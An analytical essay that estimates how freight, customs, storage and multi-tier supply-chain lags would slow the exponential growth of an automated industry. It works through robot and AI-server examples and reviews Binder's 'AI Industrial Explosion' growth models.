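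At the port of Callao, goods took an average of 16 to 17 days to get from the ship through customs, almost as long as the 18-day voyage from Rotterdam. Storage accounted for about two-thirds of that time. When processing took longer, importers kept their goods in storage for less time, which suggests that they had been using storage as a buffer against delays. They also stored some goods at the port because it charged less than other warehouses for the first few days.

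The delays also had the long tail that the safety-stock formula leaves out. Half the shipments cleared within 12 days, but some took more than 40. Carballo and colleagues estimate that missed deliveries account for only about a quarter of the cost of border processing. They attribute the rest to the time importers set aside to avoid missing deliveries, so unreliable freight may be expensive even for a plant that never runs out of parts.

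### The bullwhip effect

Buffers can also make suppliers' work harder. When demand changes, a plant's orders change by more than its use does, because it also has to adjust its stock. This is the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more at each tier upstream.

Suppose a plant uses 100 motors a day and wants 50 days' worth in transit and in the warehouse, or 5,000 motors. If its use rises to 110 a day, it wants 5,500. To make up the difference over 20 days, it orders 110 motors a day for use and 25 more for stock. The motor maker's orders rise by 35%, although use has risen by only 10%. If the motor maker takes the new rate to be permanent and follows the same rule, its own orders for copper wire rise by more than 120%. After the 20 days, the plant has its stock, its orders fall back to 110 a day, and the wire maker has far too much capacity.

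Long journeys make the swings in orders larger because they require more stock. If the target were 10 days of stock instead of 50, the same 10% rise in use would raise the plant's orders by 15% and the motor maker's by about 23%.

Actual companies amplify demand much less than this. In *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (2012), Bray and Mendelson compared what 4,689 listed US companies bought and sold between 1974 and 2008. About two-thirds of them bought more unevenly than they sold, so amplification isn't inevitable. The average amplification was 15.8% of the variability of demand, and the median was 6.7%. These are quarterly figures, so they miss swings that last only a few weeks, like the one in the example.

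A fast-growing industry might do worse than these companies. When suppliers ration scarce parts, buyers have a reason to order more than they need and cancel later. Suppliers then can't tell real growth from inflated orders, and may build too much capacity or too little.

### How much better information would help

An automated industry might forecast its needs more accurately than today's companies do, especially if one system planned both the factories and their suppliers. For the plant that uses 100 motors a day, the safety-stock formula gives a rough estimate of how much less stock it would need as a result.

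| Conditions | Safety stock |
|---|---|
| Original case, arrivals vary by 6 days | 10.1 days |
| Lead time cut from 40 days to 20, arrivals still vary by 6 days | 10.0 days |
| Demand known perfectly, arrivals still vary by 6 days | 9.9 days |
| Arrivals vary by 3 days | 5.4 days |
| Arrivals vary by 2 days | 3.9 days |
| Arrivals vary by 2 days and demand known perfectly | 3.3 days |
| Arrivals perfectly punctual | 2.1 days |

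Most of the possible reduction in stock held against late arrival comes from knowing when the goods will arrive. Perfect knowledge of demand hardly reduces this stock while the ships remain unpunctual. A faster ship reduces it no further, though it does cut the stock in transit by 20 days' worth.

Tracking can supply some of that knowledge, but two weeks' warning of a late ship helps only if the plant can build something else in the meantime or get the part from another site. Otherwise, it needs the same buffer as before. The 14-day forecasts that Kuehne+Nagel used were wrong by more than a day for nearly half the ships, so they could be improved a lot. Bad weather and port queues will limit that improvement, since even a good forecaster can't predict a typhoon six weeks ahead.

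Shared data would do more to reduce the bullwhip effect. If the motor maker could see that the plant's actual use had risen by only 10%, it would treat the rest of the order as a one-off. Its wire orders would then rise by 60% instead of more than 120%. The remaining swing comes from both companies enlarging their stocks at the same time. They could spread that over several months if they knew growth was coming, so demand forecasts would still help here.

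Reducing buffer stocks brings a greater benefit in an industry that grows quickly, because the stocks have to grow with demand. If demand doubles every 30 days, a plant that wants to keep ten days of stock has to receive 23% more parts than it uses. With four days of stock, the extra is 9%. If demand doubles once a year, even ten days of stock requires only 2% extra.

Rapid growth would make good information harder to get, however, because the industry would keep adding suppliers and routes with no track record. In the Peruvian data, border processing cost new importers as much as a tariff of almost 50%, compared with 14% for established ones. Software could probably narrow that gap by preparing documents correctly the first time, but a plant that has never used a route would still have to guess how much its deliveries will vary.

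## How delays add up across tiers of suppliers

A motor that takes 41 days to travel from Shanghai to Chicago may contain copper that has already crossed the Pacific in the opposite direction. Its magnets and bearings were also shipped, as were the parts of every other component in the finished machine. There are several ways to combine these transit times into one number, and for the same machine the largest result can be eight times the smallest.

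### The sum, the longest path and the mean lag

Suppose a factory in Chicago builds a machine for $100,000. Suppose also that all the factories involved work instantly and hold no stock, so the only delay is freight.

| Input | Cost | Time in freight |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly work in Chicago | $40,000 | None |
| Frame, from an American steelworks | $30,000 | 5 days |
| Controller, from Asia | $10,000 | 40 days |
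| Motor, from Asia, without its copper | $15,000 | 40 days |
| Copper in the motor, from Chile | $5,000 | 35 days to the motor factory, then 40 inside the motor |

The journeys add up to 5 + 40 + 40 + 35 = 120 days, but the total delay is shorter because the frame, the controller and the motor travel at the same time. The sum also depends on how many parts are counted separately. If the controller came as three separate boards in one container, the sum would rise to 200 days, but the factory would finish the machine on the same day. Tesla's Optimus robot has 28 actuators (the units that move its joints) in its body and another 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. If one truck brought them all to the assembly plant in a day, the sum would be 78 days.

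When parts travel in parallel, the assembler has to wait for whichever arrives last. If ten parts each have an independent 90% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. This risk is a reason to hold safety stock, but it doesn't justify adding the journey times together.

The longest path is the slowest route from raw material to finished machine. Here that is the copper's route, which takes 35 + 40 = 75 days. Its length determines when the first machine can be ready if nothing is in transit yet, but not how often the factory finishes machines after that.

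The mean lag is the average delay of all the inputs, each weighted by its share of the cost:

Mean lag = (share of cost 1 × lag 1) + (share of cost 2 × lag 2) + …

For the machine, that is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 75, or about 15 days. This is much shorter than the longest path because most of the money is spent on things that travel a short distance or not at all.

For an industry growing steadily and fairly slowly, the mean lag is the most useful of the three. Today's spending on inputs pays for machines that the industry will finish, on average, 15 days from now. If the industry grows by 1% in 15 days, it has to spend about 1% more on inputs than it would if freight were instant. This approximation fails when growth is so fast that demand changes a lot during the longest journeys, because the slowest inputs then matter out of proportion to their share of the cost.

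### What economists have measured

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk called the mean lag the "average period of production" in 1889, and economists have argued since about how to define it. Lewin and Cachanosky (2018), in *The Average Period of Production*, call his purely physical version a "chimera" in the general case and favour one based on value. Days of freight for a tonne of steel and for a gram of gold can't be averaged sensibly without a common unit, such as cost.

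*An 'Austrian' Model of International Specialization* (Antràs and Kulesza, 2026) shows why a cost-weighted average lag is the right one to use for small changes. In their model, a firm pays for its inputs before it sells the finished good, and has to finance them until then. A small rise in the interest rate therefore raises the cost of making one unit in proportion to the mean lag. With a mean lag of half a year, an extra percentage point of interest raises the cost by about 0.5%. In an industry that reinvests everything it makes, the growth rate plays a similar role to the interest rate, because a part in transit could have been a machine already at work.

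The weights in this model include accumulated interest, so early inputs count for more as the interest rate rises. This hardly changes the average at low rates, but very high rates change it a lot, as does very fast growth.

Antràs and Tubdenov (2024), in *Measuring the Average Period of Production*, use company accounts to measure the mean lag. They prove that for a firm in a steady state, the mean lag in years equals the firm's inventories divided by the cost of the goods it sells in a year. This is close to Little's law, with goods measured in money rather than units. For listed US manufacturers, they found a mean lag of 0.18 years, or 66 days, in 2018, up from about 47 days in 2005.

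The 66 days is longer than the 47 days of inventories in the Census Bureau's survey for 2025, mostly because the two figures use different denominators. The survey figure divides inventories by sales, which include the manufacturer's profit and overheads, while Antràs and Tubdenov divide them by the cost of the goods alone. When they adjusted similar survey data for 2018 in this way, they got about 0.20 years, or 73 days.

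Industries differ widely, and most have a mean lag of between 36 and 146 days. Averaged over 1980 to 2018, the mean lag was 30 days for stamped metal car parts, 43 for ready-mix concrete and 169 for machine tools. An automated industry would need many machine tools to grow, and the lag within the company that makes them is over four times as long as the journey from Shanghai to Chicago.

These figures each cover a single firm, but its suppliers have lags too. Suppose purchased goods account for 60% of every manufacturer's costs, and every manufacturer has a mean lag of 66 days. A firm's suppliers then add 0.6 × 66 days, their suppliers add 0.36 × 66 days, and so on. Including the firm's own lag, the total approaches 66 ÷ 0.4, or 165 days. This is a rough estimate, since some purchases are services or raw materials with quite different lags.

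Steelmakers buy machines and machine makers buy steel, so the longest path back through a supply chain has no natural end. The mean lag is still finite, because each step back accounts for a smaller share of the cost.

### A robot, from a Chilean mine to Chicago

A humanoid robot is a good test case because it has many tiers of suppliers and some of its materials travel long distances. McKinsey estimates that actuators make up 40–60% of the cost of the robot's parts, sensors 10–20%, computing 10–15%, and the structure and batteries 5–10% each. The calculation below uses 50% for actuators.

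The robot's copper starts in Chile. It takes a day to reach port and spends 35 days at sea. It then goes to a smelter, a wire maker, a motor maker, an actuator maker and a robot assembler, all in eastern China and each a day from the next by truck. The finished robot takes 41 days to reach Chicago. If the robot contains 5 kg of copper at $12 a kilogram, the copper costs $60, or 0.2% of a $30,000 parts bill, the bottom of McKinsey's range.

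The magnets need no sea voyage before the robot is finished, since China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths and does 90% of the world's magnet processing and refining. McKinsey names Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, both Japanese, among the few established gearbox makers, so the gearboxes are assumed to come from Japan and take 12 days from door to door. The cost shares of magnets and gearboxes are also assumptions.

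Suppose goods spend 66 days in each plant, the US manufacturing average. Roughly a third of manufacturers' inventories are unfinished goods, so the table lists 22 days per plant as production and 44 as storage. Unfinished parts spend most of the 22 days waiting between machines.

| Path | Share of parts cost | Freight | Production | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.2% | 81 days | 110 days | 220 days | 411 days |
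| Magnets | 1% | 46 | 110 | 220 | 376 |
| Gearboxes | 15% | 54 | 66 | 132 | 252 |
| Motors and other actuator parts | 33.8% | 43 | 66 | 132 | 241 |
| All other parts | 50% | 42 | 44 | 88 | 174 |
| Mean, weighted by cost | 100% | 44 | 56 | 111 | 211 |

The copper takes more than a year to get from the mine to Chicago, but its 35-day voyage from Chile adds less than two hours to the mean lag, because the copper is only 0.2% of the robot. The final journey to Chicago isn't much longer, but it accounts for 41 of the 44 days of freight in the mean lag because it carries the whole robot. If the buyer were a day's drive from the assembly plant, the freight part of the mean lag would fall to about four days.

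In general, a long journey slows an industry's growth more the later it comes in the supply chain, because more value is tied up in transit. Ore is cheap when it leaves the mine, and each factory along the chain adds value to the goods that are shipped onward.

Freight accounts for about a fifth of the total on both the copper path and the average. Storage accounts for about half and is probably the easiest part to shorten. The first robot of a new design wouldn't wait for storage, because every plant would use the parts as soon as they arrived. If all the copper had to come fresh from the mine, the first robot would take 81 days of freight and at most 110 days of production. But copper is a standard material that anyone can buy from a warehouse in China, so in practice the first robot would wait for new gearboxes or actuators.

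### An AI server, from wafer to data centre

Moving chips is quick compared with making them. Accenture's *Harnessing the power of the semiconductor value chain* describes a global industry, with designs from Silicon Valley, equipment from the United States, Europe and Japan, specialty chemicals from Europe and East Asia, manufacturing in East Asia, and packaging and testing in Southeast Asia.

The most advanced work is more concentrated than that list suggests. In 2021, BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea had 8%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but a server's main components can still go through several stages of production without leaving Taiwan.

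Suppose blank silicon wafers come from Japan and a Taiwanese plant (a fab) makes them into processors. A packaging plant nearby joins the processors to memory chips flown in from South Korea. Another Taiwanese factory mounts the packages on boards and flies them to Mexico, where an assembler builds and tests the racks. A truck then takes them to a data centre in Texas.

All the times and cost shares below are assumptions, meant only to be realistic. Processing a wafer takes 100 days, packaging 30, board assembly 7 and rack assembly 14. Blank wafers take 30 days to make, and ordinary components take 20. Each flight takes 4 days from door to door, the wafers' sea journey from Japan takes 12, the truck from Mexico takes 3 and every other journey takes 1. Each plant stores parts for 14 days in total, much less than in the robot chain, because buyers of scarce and expensive chips try to use them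 straight away.

| Path | Share of cost | Freight | Production | Storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank silicon wafers | About 0.1% | 21 days | 181 days | 70 days | 272 days |
| Processors | 40% | 9 | 151 | 56 | 216 |
| Memory | 20% | 12 | 151 | 56 | 219 |
| Boards, power and networking | 25% | 8 | 41 | 42 | 91 |
| Racks and cooling | 15% | 4 | 34 | 28 | 66 |
| Mean, weighted by cost | 100% | 9 | 106 | 48 | 163 |

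The mean for production is too high, because a fab doesn't spend all its money on the first day. If it adds labour, chemicals and machine time evenly over the 100 days, the average lag inside the fab is 50 days. Antràs and Tubdenov show that this halving holds for any process that uses its inputs at a constant rate. It reduces the mean time in production to about 76 days and the total to 133. Freight is then about 6% of the mean lag, compared with a fifth for the robot.

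The conclusion depends on flying the boards. If they went from Taiwan to Mexico by sea, taking 40 days, freight would add about 39 days to the mean lag instead of 9. Doing the packaging in a different country wouldn't change much, since one more flight is short compared with the time in the fab.

The table includes only what goes into the server. A growing industry would also need new fabs, and their equipment comes from several continents. Shipping a lithography machine (which prints the circuits on the wafer) from the Netherlands delays the servers that a new fab will make, though not those that an existing fab is already making. In a fast-growing industry, the mean lag therefore has to include the machine's transit time, weighted by the machine's share of the cost.

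### How many steps and borders chains have

The two examples have between two and five plants on each path. A broader measure suggests this is typical. *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows* (Antràs, Chor and colleagues, 2012) calculates how far each of 426 US industries was from final use in 2002. It assigns 1 to output that goes straight to final users, 2 to output that passes through one other industry first, and so on. An industry's "upstreamness" is the average of these values over everything it sells. An industry that sells half its output directly to final users and half through one other industry has an upstreamness of 1.5.

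The average across industries was 2.09, so a typical industry's output was about one step from final use. Car making had the lowest possible value, 1.00, and petrochemicals had the highest, 4.65. Copper smelting was close to the top at 4.36. The copper in the robot example passes through four more plants after the smelter, which would give it a value of 5.

Final use in these data includes investment as well as consumption, so a machine tool's supply chain ends when a factory buys it. The measure is therefore fairly suitable for an industry that builds machines, since it counts the steps to the finished machine and not to whatever the machine later makes.

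The calculation's exact values may be wrong. Aroca, Dietzenbacher and colleagues argue in *Beyond Commodities and Industries* that it seems to have been implemented incorrectly because it used tables that list commodities and industries separately. It would still be surprising if a better calculation put copper smelting near the end of the chain, and Antràs and colleagues found a similar ranking of industries in European data.

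A bigger limitation for freight is that upstreamness counts every step equally, regardless of distance. Sending copper wire to a motor factory across the street counts as much as sending a robot across the Pacific, so multiplying upstreamness by 40 days would greatly overstate the delay.

Border crossings are a somewhat better guide. Muradov (2016), in *Counting borders in global value chains*, used trade and production data for 40 countries to estimate how many borders a country's exports cross on the way to their final users, including borders they cross as parts of other products. The count is weighted by value and is at least 1, since every export crosses a border. For pairs of countries in 2010, it ranged from about 1 to 2.6. It was higher between regions such as Europe and Asia than within them, and changed little between 2001 and 2010.

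In the same data, the chains that ended abroad averaged 0.43 border crossings per production stage in 2010, and China's averaged only 0.35. More than half of the steps therefore took place within a country, even for goods that ended up in another one. Some factories on opposite sides of a border are also very close together, while a journey within China or the United States can take days.

These averages are hard to reconcile with the popular claim that a chip crosses borders 70 or more times before it reaches the customer. People usually repeat the number without listing the crossings, and it should be treated as unconfirmed. Seventy consecutive crossings, at four days per flight, would take 280 days in freight alone, which is longer than the slowest path in the server table takes from start to finish, including production and storage.

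A count of 70 could be right if it added up the separate border crossings of all the chemicals, gases, tools and parts involved. But it would then be adding up parallel journeys, which is also the problem with the 78 days for Optimus's actuators. In the server example, the processors cross two borders and the memory crosses three. The average weighted by cost is also about two.

### Do long journeys follow one another?

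The argument that freight sets a floor on doubling time assumes that delays add up across each tier of suppliers. In the robot chain, they do add up for the copper, which must leave Chile before it can become part of a motor and then travels to Chicago in the robot. But only two of the copper's seven journeys are long. Most of the factories in between are close together, and the path with both long journeys accounts for 0.2% of the robot's cost. The rest of the robot makes one long journey, at the end, though the gearboxes make a short sea crossing first.

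If the boards travel by air, no journey in the server supply chain takes long. The chain's slow steps happen one after another, but they take place inside factories.

Automation could increase the share of a machine's cost that comes from materials shipped long distances twice. Today's cost shares include a lot of human labour, while primary metals alone are nearly 7% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of sectors. If metal worth 7% of a machine's cost made a 35-day voyage as ore, that would add about two and a half days to the mean lag. This is far more than the two hours added by the robot's copper, but much less than the 41 days for shipping finished robots across the Pacific.

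That last journey therefore matters most. If Chinese factories make robots and ship them to Chicago to build more industry there, the robots' entire value is in transit for 41 days. If Chicago keeps importing its robots instead of making them from local parts, the delay recurs in every generation. Each generation then involves only one long journey instead of three, but that journey affects nearly all of the cost.

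Cheap parts from far away can stop production if they run out. Magnets are perhaps 1% of the cost of a robot, but its motors won't work without them. Elon Musk has said that magnet supply constraints affected the production of Optimus. McKinsey mentions this alongside China's changes to export licensing, not slow shipping. The mean lag doesn't capture such shortages because it is calculated as if supplies keep coming.

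But cheap parts cost little to stockpile. Enough copper for six months of robot production at the current rate costs about 0.1% of a year's spending on parts. If production doubled every year, that stock would last about five months. If production doubled every 30 days, it would last 71 days, still twice as long as the voyage from Chile.

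## How much delay slows exponential growth

A stockpile of copper keeps a robot plant running, but freight delays still slow growth because the industry can't use the robots it has built while they are crossing the Pacific. How much the delay slows growth depends on how fast the industry would grow without it, and a model with only one good is enough to show the relationship.

### One good and one delay

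Suppose an industry makes a single product, a machine that builds copies of itself. K is the number of machines at work, and each one builds A new machines a day. If new machines start work immediately, K grows at the rate A and doubles every 0.69/A days.

Now suppose each new machine spends τ days in transit first. The machines that start work today are the ones the industry built τ days ago, when it had fewer machines to build them with. If K grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

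g = A·e^(−gτ)

The growth rate, g, is on both sides of the equation because delay slows growth, and an industry that grows slowly has grown less since it built the machines now arriving. The easiest way to solve the equation is to guess g, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until the result barely changes.

An industry that doubles every 253 days without delay has a growth rate A of 1 per year, or 0.00274 per day. With a 30-day delay, its growth rate g satisfies g = A × e^(−30g), which can be solved by repeated substitution. Starting with g = A on the right-hand side gives 0.00274 × e^(−0.082), or 0.00252. The next round gives 0.00254, and further rounds don't change it at this precision. The delay therefore lengthens the doubling time to 273 days and cuts the growth rate by 7%. If the industry would otherwise double every 30 days, the same delay lengthens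 the doubling time to 47 days and cuts the growth rate by 36%.

The delay costs 20 days of doubling time in the first case and 17 in the second. These are similar because there is an upper limit. The doubling time is 0.69/g with the delay and 0.69/A without it, and the equation gives 1/A = e^(−gτ)/g. The difference between the two doubling times is therefore

0.69 × (1 − e^(−gτ))/g

For any positive x, 1 − e^(−x) is less than x, so the delay always adds less than 0.69τ to the doubling time. A 30-day delay adds at most 21 days, however productive the machines are. The increase is smaller than the delay because, in this model, the older machines keep building while the new ones travel. If they sat idle until each ship docked, every voyage would add its full 30 days.

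| Doubling time without freight | With a 10-day delay | With a 30-day delay | With a 60-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 days | 260 | 273 | 292 |
| 120 days | 127 | 139 | 157 |
| 60 days | 67 | 78 | 94 |
| 30 days | 36 | 47 | 60 |
| 15 days | 21 | 30 | 41 |

The bottom right-hand entry is shorter than the delay, so freight doesn't set a minimum doubling time here. But doubling in less time than the delay requires very productive machines. With a 30-day delay, machines would have to be able to double every 15 days without the delay in order to double every 30 days with it. To double every 15 days with the delay, they would have to be able to double in less than 4 days without it, and to double every 10 days, in about 30 hours.

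Better machines therefore bring diminishing returns. If the machines become 10% more productive, the growth rate rises by 9% in the industry that doubles every 273 days, but by only 7% in the one that doubles every 47 days. The faster industry has more of its capital in transit, with 56 machines on their way for every 100 at work, compared with 8 in the slower one.

### When a few inputs are slow

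Real machines have many inputs with different lags. Suppose 90% of a machine's cost goes on inputs that take 10 days to become useful and 10% on inputs that take 200 days. The cost-weighted mean lag is 29 days, so one might expect these lags to slow growth about as much as a uniform delay of 30 days.

But the industry has to commit the slow inputs 200 days ahead, for the larger number of machines it will be finishing by then. Today's spending on an input with lag τ has to be e^(gτ) times what today's finished machines contain. The equation becomes

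A = g × (0.9·e^(10g) + 0.1·e^(200g))

With a single lag, this is the earlier equation rearranged. With these two lags, the doubling time rises from 253 days to about 275 for the slow industry and from 30 days to about 60 for the fast one. A uniform lag of 29 days would give 272 and 46. Compared with that uniform lag, the uneven lags add three days to the slow industry's doubling time and two weeks to the fast one's.

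An industry that doubles every 60 days grows tenfold in 200 days. If it has to buy a slow input 200 days before the machines that use it are finished, it must buy ten times as much of that input as its newly finished machines contain. An input that makes up a tenth of the machines' cost then takes up half of current spending. At a doubling time of 275 days, it takes up only 15%.

The limit of 0.69τ applies only to a delay that is the same for every input. The fast industry here had uneven lags with a mean of 29 days, and its doubling time rose by 30 days, more than the limit would allow. The limit does apply to a uniform delay added to uneven lags. If every input takes another 30 days to arrive, the doubling time rises by no more than 21 days.

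Slow inputs matter less if they are cheap enough. The copper in the robot example makes up 0.2% of the cost of the robot's parts and spends 81 days in freight. If robot production doubled every 30 days, spending on copper at any time would be 6.5 times the cost of the copper in the robots being finished then, or 1.3% of the cost of their parts. The finished robot's 41-day journey would matter much more, because it multiplies the whole cost by 2.6.

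### Where the estimates of a year come from

These examples take the doubling time without freight as given. *The Industrial Explosion*, written by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, estimates a doubling time of about a year, based on how long robots and factories using present technology would take to reproduce themselves as a group.

Davidson and Hadshar don't model freight. Even if every piece of capital had the robot's mean freight lag of 44 days, their doubling time would rise from 365 days to about 394. Freight delays would matter much more in their later stage, when doubling takes weeks or days. A 30-day delay would lengthen a one-week doubling time to 20 days, unless the machines no longer needed anything from far away.

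Binder reaches a similar figure from government statistics in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series he published on the forum LessWrong in May and June 2026. Part 1 uses US input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. Binder adds data on the equipment and buildings each sector owns and how quickly they wear out.

Each sector's output has to cover the inputs that other sectors use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, and new capital. Binder sets consumption and exports to zero, so that everything left over becomes new capital. He then looks for the mix of sectors in which all of them can grow at the same rate. Written for all the sectors at once, the condition is

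(I − M − D)x = gBx

Here x lists the output of each sector, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. For each dollar of output, M gives the inputs used up, D the capital worn out and B the capital needed. The value of g that solves the equation with positive output in every sector is the von Neumann growth rate. No other mix of outputs can sustain faster growth.

With only one sector, the matrices become ordinary numbers. If producing a dollar of yearly output requires 50 cents of capital, wears out 10 cents of that capital and uses up 50 cents of inputs, then 40 cents is left for expansion, and g is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 per year. This is A in the one-good model.

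For the US economy, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.56 per year (doubling in about 15 months) with plants running as they do today, 0.79 (about 10½ months) if they run around the clock with realistic stoppages, and 1.26 (about 6½ months) if they never stop. These rates include the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers.

These are also maximum rates, and it is uncertain whether anyone would try to reach them. Vasco Grilo made this objection when he reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Freight delays matter less when growth is slower. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and a 30-day delay would lengthen that by at most 3%.

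### Lags for equipment and buildings

Part 1 of the series then adds lags as in the two-input example, by multiplying the capital each sector needs by e^(gτ). It uses one lag for structures, such as factories and power plants, and another for everything else. The table gives the annual growth rate when plants run around the clock.

| Equipment lag | No structure lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
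|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The one-good equation comes close to these results. If both lags are 0.25 years, it gives a growth rate of 0.67, compared with 0.66 in the table. If both are 0.5 years, it gives 0.59, compared with 0.58. So it seems a reasonable guide to cases that Binder didn't calculate.

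An equipment lag of 0.1 years is about 37 days, slightly less than the container's journey from Shanghai to Chicago. With a structure lag of half a year, this equipment lag reduces growth from 0.68 to 0.66 per year and lengthens the doubling time from about 372 days to 383. Rounding makes the 11-day increase approximate, but it is well under the 25-day limit for a uniform delay of 37 days because equipment is only about half of the capital.

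Buildings matter more because they take longer. Shortening the structure lag from a year to half a year, with the same equipment lag, raises growth from 0.59 to 0.66. A half-year structure lag corresponds to about a year of construction, since builders add materials gradually and the average piece waits only half that time. Binder thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months, for an average lag of two to three months at most.

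An equipment lag of 37 days has to cover everything between making a machine and using it, including transport, installation and testing. Binder considers a lag of several weeks to several months realistic. A machine that spends 41 days in freight and 50 being installed would fall in the 0.25-year row, where growth with a half-year structure lag is 0.63.

Part 1 also leaves out much of the freight. Its lags apply only to finished capital goods, and the steel, motors and wire that go into them reach the factory instantly. A four-tier supply chain in Part 1 therefore has no more delay than a one-tier chain.

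### Shipping times for each input

Binder fills this gap in Part 3 of the series by giving each sector its own construction time, adding a start-up period for plants such as steelworks and chip fabs, and putting lags on the inputs that factories use up. An input's lag is mainly the time it takes to make plus the time it takes to ship, though a few materials, such as precast concrete, also need time to cure. Most manufactured inputs take one to three weeks to make, iron and steel take three days, and the most advanced chips take 90 days.

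Binder bases shipping times on the main way each commodity travels, which he takes from the US Commodity Flow Survey. He sorts commodities into seven categories, including local trucks, bulk rail and road, ocean shipping and air cargo, with exceptions for particular goods. He assumes AI would shorten shipping times by a factor of 1.3 to 3 and most production times by a factor of 3.

With the shortened lags, the maximum growth rate is 0.68 per year, compared with 0.79 when everything is instant. Construction, production and shipping together therefore cost about 14% of the growth rate, and buildings account for most of it. This is close to what the simpler method gives. (Part 3 quotes 0.63 for a half-year structure lag and a 0.1-year equipment lag, whereas Part 1's table has 0.66 for the same pair. The series doesn't reconcile the two figures, but the difference is too small to affect the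 argument.)

A threefold cut in shipping times is too optimistic for container ships, but the error has little effect when industry takes about a year to double. If Binder had assumed that a 41-day journey would fall to 14 days and it didn't, the extra 27 days would add at most 19 days to the doubling time, even if every input made the journey.

Storage could be a larger omission. Binder assumes that factories use inputs as soon as they arrive. US manufacturers are far from this today, and in the robot example storage contributed 111 days to the mean lag, compared with 44 for freight. An automated industry would have good reasons to hold less stock, but it would still need some as long as its ships didn't arrive on schedule.

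The lags on finished equipment are mostly manufacturing time, such as nine to twelve months for an aircraft. Binder describes the shipping times as applying to the inputs that factories use up. If he doesn't also count the finished machine's trip to its buyer, he has left out the trip that mattered most for the robot. Part 1's table suggests that adding another 37 days to the lag on all equipment would lower the growth rate by around 0.02 per year.

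Most of Part 3 covers reasons growth could be faster. An economy without human workers doesn't need offices or driver's cabs, and AI could run the average plant nearly as well as the best ones. Cheap robot labour would also make older production methods that used more workers and less machinery worthwhile again, including some from 1947. Finally, durable machines are a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because they are a tiny part of the capital stock for most of their working lives. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would be better, although their replacements would have to make the same journey.

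Binder's central estimate with these changes is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. His most favourable combination gives 1.84 per year, or a doubling time of about 138 days. At that rate, another month of delay on every input could lengthen the doubling time by up to 15%, compared with about 6% at the original rate.

### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

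Much shorter doubling times need better technology. In Part 4, Binder considers this for one sector, electricity. He starts with the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate the energy that went into building it. If a solar farm takes 10 days to generate that energy, solar power can't grow faster than 0.1 per day, even if everything except energy is free. Today's solar panels have a payback time of about a year.

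Most of the material in a solar panel is there to protect it for 25 years. Binder designs a system that needs to last only one year, with solar cells in a thin plastic film that a machine rolls out and staples to the ground. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it up to 1,000 km. With batteries and a 1,000 km line, the system has a payback time of 10.4 days.

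Building the factories that make the panels and cables also takes energy, and in a fast-growing industry the factories are too new to have spread that energy over many products. Counting this energy lengthens the doubling time, as does counting the days that materials spend in furnaces and refining tanks and the time it takes to build the factories.

| Design | Energy payback, without factories | Shortest doubling time with factories | With factories and lags, but no transport delay |
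|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Binder then adds the same delay to every link in the supply chain, for both factory and grid materials, to represent transport, loading and storage. With delays of up to 12 days per link, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month. It is about ten days for designs with little or no transport delay.

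The one-good equation gives a similar answer. With two or three links per material at 12 days each, the freight delay is 24 to 36 days. Adding this delay to the design that doubles in 16 days raises its doubling time to between 29 and 34 days, which is roughly double but still only weeks.

Trucks and trains within one country usually need less than twelve days per link, but most sea freight needs more. A bulk carrier takes about twelve days to bring iron ore from Australia to China, not counting loading or queueing. If every input had to make one 41-day journey, the doubling time of the 16-day design would rise to about 36 days. The cargo's weight is less of a problem than the transit time. Binder includes the energy needed to move each component an average of 1,000 km, and finds it negligible compared with the energy needed to make the component.

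The design also depends on technology that doesn't yet exist at scale. Its solar cells use perovskites, crystals that absorb light in a very thin layer, and nobody has shown that its battery catalyst would last a year. Binder used Anthropic's AI model Claude to help design the system and work out the lightest possible version of each of the 36 kinds of plant that would make it. He checked the largest contributors against today's industries, most of which take longer to repay the energy used to build their capital.

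There is little comparable work to test Part 4's result against. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for more engineering studies that make explicit assumptions about AI, and names Binder's as the only public example that comes to mind. The result is best taken as evidence that, if someone could build the power system in question, freight alone wouldn't stop it from doubling in about a month.

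### The first few doublings

All the results so far assume steady growth, with every sector expanding at the same rate. Today's economy is far from that state because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals, so its mix of sectors would have to change first. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models that change sector by sector while holding consumption fixed.

Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every other sector needs it and it is slow to expand. If plants run around the clock and the economy reinvests as much as it can, utility output doubles in 2.4 years with no lag, 4.1 years with a half-year lag on all new capital, and 5.6 years with a one-year lag.

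The half-year lag therefore adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, whereas the steady-growth formula gives a limit of about four months. The limit fails because each early round of building depends on the one before, so the lag is added several times. The economy has to make more machine tools before it can make enough machinery for new metal plants, and it needs the metal to build power stations.

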